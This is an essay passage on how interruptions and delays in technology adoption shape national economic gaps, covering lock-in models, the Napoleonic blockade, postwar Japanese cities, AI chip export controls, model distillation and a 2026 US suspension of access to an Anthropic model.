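Lost knowledge can usually be recovered after a delay, since people who worked something out once can probably do it again. But Lee thinks restarting the chip industry without its staff could take decades. If the rest of the world doubled its output every year, anyone delayed by 20 years would fall behind by a factor of about a million, unless the others' output reached a limit first.

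Economists use the term lock-in for a related effect, in which early chance events decide which technology everyone uses. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David described the case of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it because offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it.

The economist Brian Arthur published a model of the process in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits from earlier buyers of the same technology. Suppose getting the technology they prefer is worth an extra 10 to a buyer, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once A is more than 10 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again.

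If A and B start with the same number of buyers, and B is unavailable while the next dozen arrive, A wins for good. If B were already 30 buyers ahead, the same interruption would leave it 18 ahead and would not change the outcome. The timing of an interruption can therefore matter more than its length.

Lock-in does not necessarily leave anyone behind, because people who wanted B can buy A. The loss is greatest for a country that has built its industry around B. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a keyboard much better than QWERTY was weak, so typists may have lost little by staying with QWERTY.

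### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the entire world. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain one just by growing faster, without attacking anyone.

If growth speeds up with size, the largest economy pulls away from each of the others. But countries that trade grow together, so the rest of the world could form a larger bloc. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could reach about 70%, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. (Eight times a quarter would be 200%, so the calculation works only for the ratio between the United States and everyone else. That would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3,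 or 73%.)

No country could easily do without the specialised machines that others make. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months, and Davidson thinks a government intent on dominance might accept that. Its partners might be more reluctant, because they could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal players abandon the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later abandon the remaining 25.

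Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by directing production in places like Germany. The new robots would then be on German soil, where other firms could study them. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a bloc of allies that restricted AI exports to authoritarian countries.

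The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks copying would be much less of an obstacle. In a debate with Davidson under a LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that people take apart and copy products at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a copy that took a year to make would be behind by a century of normal progress. In the equation dx/dt = d − cx, the leader's faster growth would act like a very large d, while c stayed about the same.

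Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Kokotajlo had been imagining a superintelligence in only one country, while Davidson had been imagining followers with somewhat weaker systems. Davidson then accepted that a six-month lead during a very fast software explosion could be too large for reverse engineering to overcome. But he expected followers to get equally good AI once software progress levelled off, and they could then catch up if the industrial explosion still had years to run.

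Kokotajlo expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. The growth rate this requires depends on the leader's starting share. If a country has a quarter of the machinery and everyone else's stock stays constant, it has to triple its own stock in six months, which means doubling every 3.8 months. A country with 1% would have to double its stock every four weeks. If the country with a quarter doubled its machinery yearly, it would have only 32% of the world's total after six months. Davidson forecasts roughly yearly doubling soon after human-level AI, which makes a six-month lead look insufficient, although he thinks faster growth is more plausible after a software explosion.

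The company with the best AI might also need help from others. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with a competitor that was behind. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its staff and suppliers. Stealing a design is much faster than setting up a factory, so ASML's bargaining position would be stronger if the leader needed many machines quickly.

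A lead that gave the leader much better weapons could be decisive before the leader produced half of world output. Kokotajlo thinks a lead of 20 to 40 years in military technology would have been enough during the past century. If technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of normal progress. Kokotajlo made a similar case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), though he later wrote that one of its key arguments was flawed. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead. This holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, but British technology is not 90 years behind.

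But the leader in AI might not lead in industry for long. The same Forethought discussion considers whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one. Suppose a democracy starts two years earlier and grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, while its rival reinvests more and grows at 0.8. The rival would catch up six years after its own start.

The most direct way to make a temporary lead permanent is to claim something that nobody can make more of. Davidson's example is the Sun's energy, nearly all of which misses the Earth. If a country produced 90% of world output when collecting that energy in space became possible, it might claim 90% of the energy. Other countries could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy between them. A country with 60% of output might get only 60% of the energy, unless being first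 let it take more. Either country would have to defend its claim once its rivals had equally good technology, but it could use most of the Sun's energy to do so.

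## Historical and current evidence on interrupted adoption

In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent, hoping to ruin Britain's economy. One of Britain's main exports was cotton yarn, and French spinners could not compete with it. France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies (early machines that spun many threads at once) in 1790, when Britain had 18,000. At the start of the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British machine-spun yarn did in London.

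The blockade lasted only a few years and sheltered some parts of France much more than others, so economists can use it to test whether a temporary interruption has lasting effects.

### French cotton behind the blockade

French troops guarded the northern coast fairly well. But the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and British goods could also enter through Spain after a revolt against French rule began there in 1808. Yarn bound for a town near the Channel used to make a short sea crossing, but now it arrived, if at all, after a long trip around the edge of Europe. The change was much smaller for southern towns.

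Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used shipping reports from the time to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (district) before and during the wars. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land. By this measure, the average distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Juhász then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812 with the formula

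spindles per 1,000 people = department's usual level + national change + γ × ln(distance to London)

A spindle holds one thread, so the number of spindles measures how much a department could spin. The estimate for γ was 33, so a department whose distance to London doubled gained about 23 more spindles per 1,000 people than one whose distance stayed the same.

Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The two leading departments in 1803 were around Lyon, but by 1812 the leaders were in the north. Most of the growth, at least in the first few years, came from new firms. Near the Spanish border, modern spinning firms went bankrupt. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, did not shift north in the same way, so a general northern boom is unlikely to explain the shift in spinning.

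The difference outlasted the blockade by generations. Juhász estimates that for each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The original machines can't explain this, because a spinning jenny wore out in about ten years. France had about three times as many spindles in 1840 as in 1812, and nearly five times as many in 1887, so the sheltered departments' lead grew about as fast as the industry did.

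The wider benefits did fade. The published version, Juhász (2018), reports that the sheltered regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

The study's long-run estimates could be fairly inaccurate, because the statistical link between the blockade and the number of spindles in 1812 is weak by the usual test. France also kept tariffs and other barriers against British cotton after 1815, so its spinners never faced unrestricted British competition. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, notes that the French cotton industry was still strikingly backward around 1860 and thinks the continued protection must be part of the reason. Juhász answers such doubts by pointing out that France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but that cotton made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828.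 The study is therefore good evidence that a temporary difference between regions can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence that a few years of protection made French firms competitive with British ones.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

American bombers destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical Japanese city they targeted during the Second World War. They left about 80% of Japan's cities almost untouched, so the war sharply changed the cities' relative sizes. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), asked whether that change lasted.

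They followed 303 cities and estimated how each city's later growth depended on the population it had gained or lost because of the bombing:

later growth = b × wartime change + other influences

Davis and Weinstein's initial estimate was that the bombed cities regained about 105% of their wartime loss between 1947 and 1960. But some of these cities had been growing quickly before the war and would probably have grown anyway. After allowing for that, Davis and Weinstein found that the cities had recovered about three-quarters of their loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

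Returning refugees probably explain much of the recovery in most bombed cities, because the bombs killed only about 1% of the population on average and drove out many more. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth trends, even though the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% and 8.5% of their people, according to the study's figures, which are too low. Government money wasn't the main reason for the recovery either. In the hardest-hit cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, out of totals between 55% and 96%.

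Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list similar findings for Germany after the same war and for Vietnam after the American bombing. In a 2008 follow-up, Davis and Weinstein found that Japanese cities usually regained even the industries they had before.

### Why one shock lasted and the other faded

Davis and Weinstein explain the recovery mostly by geography. A river, a harbour or a flat plain is still there after an air raid, and it attracts people back. Japan's most densely populated regions were also mostly the same in 1998 as in 1600.

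Knowledge probably mattered too. Most of the people who had run Japan's factories survived and could rebuild what was lost. In France, the wars changed where people could learn. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French spies could steal blueprints, and French mill owners hired some British engineers, but few French workers had any practice. The American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) compares the tacit knowledge they lacked to riding a bicycle. The blockade let northern spinners stay in business for a few years while they were still bad at the job and learning it.

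The age of an industry or a settlement seems to matter as well. In Brian Arthur's model of lock-in, an interruption decides the outcome only if it comes before one side is far ahead. Machine spinning in France was only a few decades old when the blockade began. The American West was also still being settled when an earthquake struck San Francisco in 1906. The worst-hit cities grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly than undamaged ones until 1970, which would make them about 40% smaller over 70 years. New migrants had other young cities to choose from, so they had less reason to settle in the damaged ones.

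These cases suggest that losing the chance to learn how to make and use machines is more serious than losing the machines themselves, especially while an industry is new. A country with experienced chip engineers could probably rebuild a bombed factory in several years, but one that missed the early years of the industry might struggle even with the money and the blueprints, as France did with cotton.

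### How late most countries have been

Most countries have adopted most technologies late, even without a blockade. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries, and estimates that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention (47 in the 2008 version). It attributes at least a quarter of the income differences between countries to these delays. But Japan before the Second World War, and later South Korea, Taiwan and their neighbours, cut their delays sharply during the decades when they grew fastest.

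Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power.

| Technology | Invented | Average delay before a country adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
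| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

In developing economies, the delay in adopting new technologies has halved roughly every 57 years, measured by when each technology was invented. The delay started out shorter in rich countries and has fallen more slowly there, so the gap has narrowed. But the newest figures probably exaggerate the improvement. The data on 4G end in 2023, only 14 years after its launch, so the average leaves out countries that take longer than that to adopt it.

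A country can also have telephones for decades and still have very few of them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a study of 25 technologies, separates when a technology reaches a country from how much the country then uses it. Fink and colleagues put technology use in developing economies at 53% of the rich-country level, but that average seems to include the rich countries themselves. Leaving them out gives about 43%.

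For technologies invented before 1990, this second gap grew over time. For each century later that a technology was invented, developing economies' use of it was about 25% lower relative to rich countries. Fink and colleagues find the opposite for mobile networks and say poorer countries leapt ahead with 4G. But their mobile data count people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so the data are weak evidence about use.

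Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, measured how quickly followers catch up once a technology has spread to them. For a typical technology, the gap closed by about 4% a year. With c = 0.04, the catch-up formula from the previous section gives 17 years to close half the gap, measured in logarithms. They found that catch-up was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

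None of these technologies could build more of itself without people. A spinning jenny could not make another jenny, and somebody had to train each new spinner. If robots doubled their own number every year, a leader could gain far more in 17 years than Britain ever gained from cotton. But a follower might also need much less help, because it would not have to train a generation of workers and one shipload of robots could be enough to start. We can therefore infer little from history about whether gaps would close faster or slower in an automated economy.

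### Lost tools in Tasmania

Tasmania is the best-known case in which isolation may have caused people to lose technology. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish remains appear in older archaeological sites but disappear from the record between three and four thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland.

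The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population, perhaps 4,000 people, had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or talent, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

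where N is the number of learners, α is the skill that a typical learner fails to pick up, and β measures how much the results vary. A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the teacher. If α is nine times β, skill declines in any group smaller than about 4,500. A group of 4,000 would slowly lose the skill, while a group of 40,000 would get better at it.

Critics doubt that anything went wrong in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. People who can catch seals and gather shellfish may have little reason to fish. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to complicated tools is weak, and that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and other relatives instead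 of seeking the best expert. Henrich and others answered with laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept difficult skills better than smaller ones.

The critics have the better case on Tasmania, because the tools disappeared thousands of years after the island was isolated and nobody can tell whether people forgot them or stopped wanting them. Henrich's model is still useful for thinking about rare skills, such as the ones Timothy B. Lee expects the world would lose if everyone in the chip industry vanished. It applies much less to software, because a copied AI system is identical to the original. No skill is lost in copying (α is zero), so even a single copy preserves it.

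### Who uses AI

AI has spread quickly. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, includes generative AI in its chart of shrinking adoption delays. As with older technologies, countries differ much more in how much they use AI than in when it arrived.

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the "Global South". Six months earlier, the shares had been about 23% and 13%. Microsoft described this as a widening divide because the gap grew by about one percentage point, but the ratio stayed at about 1.75, as use grew at much the same rate in both groups. The percentage-point gap would eventually have to shrink if use in rich countries came close to 100%.

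The countries that build AI do not necessarily use it most. Microsoft put the share of people using AI at over 60% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but about 28% in the United States. A small country can become a heavy user by buying access from abroad, as long as foreign suppliers keep selling it.

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) expect the gap between countries to widen. They point out that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that the United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. They argue that governments that learn about AI early will build better institutions for it, and that countries will diverge more if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few places.

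The figure for computing is the most worrying part of the argument. A phone with an internet connection is enough to try AI, but running millions of AI workers takes data centres. If AI labour becomes a large part of the economy, a country could have as many AI users as the United States but only a small fraction of its AI workforce.

### Chip controls and copied answers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restrictions resemble Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines, and because they are still in force, their eventual effect is not yet known.

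Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about a fourteenth of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gap equals about 14 months of progress. The calculation is crude, because Chinese developers also use American chips and no company relies on a single site. Still, it is a reasonable guess at how far behind China would be if only chips mattered.

The actual lag seems to be shorter. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December.

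Part of the catch-up comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger AI model a large number of questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing than working out independently how to produce answers that good. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

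Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. Chinese developers have also made real improvements of their own, so for now it is safer to describe distillation as one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because if distillation explains most of the catch-up, the chip controls look more successful and Chinese engineers look less impressive.

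Distillation alone can't put a follower in the lead. Suppose American companies use each new model privately for three months before releasing it, and a rival then needs four months to copy its abilities. A rival that relies on distillation will always be at least seven months behind. If American companies kept their best models private for a year, the lag would grow to 16 months. Distillation also doesn't supply chips, so a Chinese company that matched the best American model would still have fewer copies of it at work, just as many countries had telephone technology but installed few telephones.

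The controls could also help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Like the spinners of northern France, they now have a large home market with less foreign competition, and they are getting practice. But a spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, while a leading-edge chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that the controls also restrict. Juhász has warned against applying the French result directly to the present, because companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily. Export controls are meant to stop that movement, so on this point Napoleonic France is a closer comparison than it is for most modern cases.

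### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The American government can quickly cut off access to an AI model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

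The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

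The order probably did most users little lasting harm. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. If Fable 5 made a company's work 10% faster than the next best model, losing it for 19 days would set the company back by about two days. The order also did little to put foreigners behind Americans, because Americans lost the same models.

A longer or more precise ban could do much more harm. Chipmakers got through the 2026 helium shortage partly by using stored helium, but customers can't store access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. In June, Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. A company that prepared for such an order could keep serving Americans while everyone else went without access until the ban ended. The surest protection for a foreign customer is to run an open-weight model on its own chips, because the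 model would keep working even if it was a few months out of date.

### Losing by adopting too fast

AI adoption can harm some workers even in a country where it is never interrupted. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, models workers who lose routine jobs to AI and queue for retraining. In the model, only a limited number can retrain at a time, and some of those who wait too long permanently stop looking for work.

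The paper compares economies that automate the same number of jobs in the end but at different speeds. Suppose AI displaces 1,000 workers in total, the retraining system can take 100 a year, and a tenth of those still waiting at the end of each year leave the workforce for good. If 100 workers are displaced each year for ten years, everyone can retrain immediately and nobody leaves. If 500 are displaced each year for two years, the queue takes eight years to clear, and about 265 people leave the workforce.

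In the paper's model, fast adoption can raise long-run wages for people who stay in work even as it permanently shrinks the workforce. The model's best speed for society is slower than the one companies choose, because a company that replaces its staff isn't harmed by the longer queue that everyone else then faces. This result depends on discouraged workers never coming back, but some would probably return if wages rose enough or if somebody offered them a place later.

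Waiting is one remedy, but it may put a country in a race at a disadvantage. More retraining places would also help. If the retraining system in the example could take 200 people a year, the number who gave up under fast adoption would fall from about 265 to about 126.
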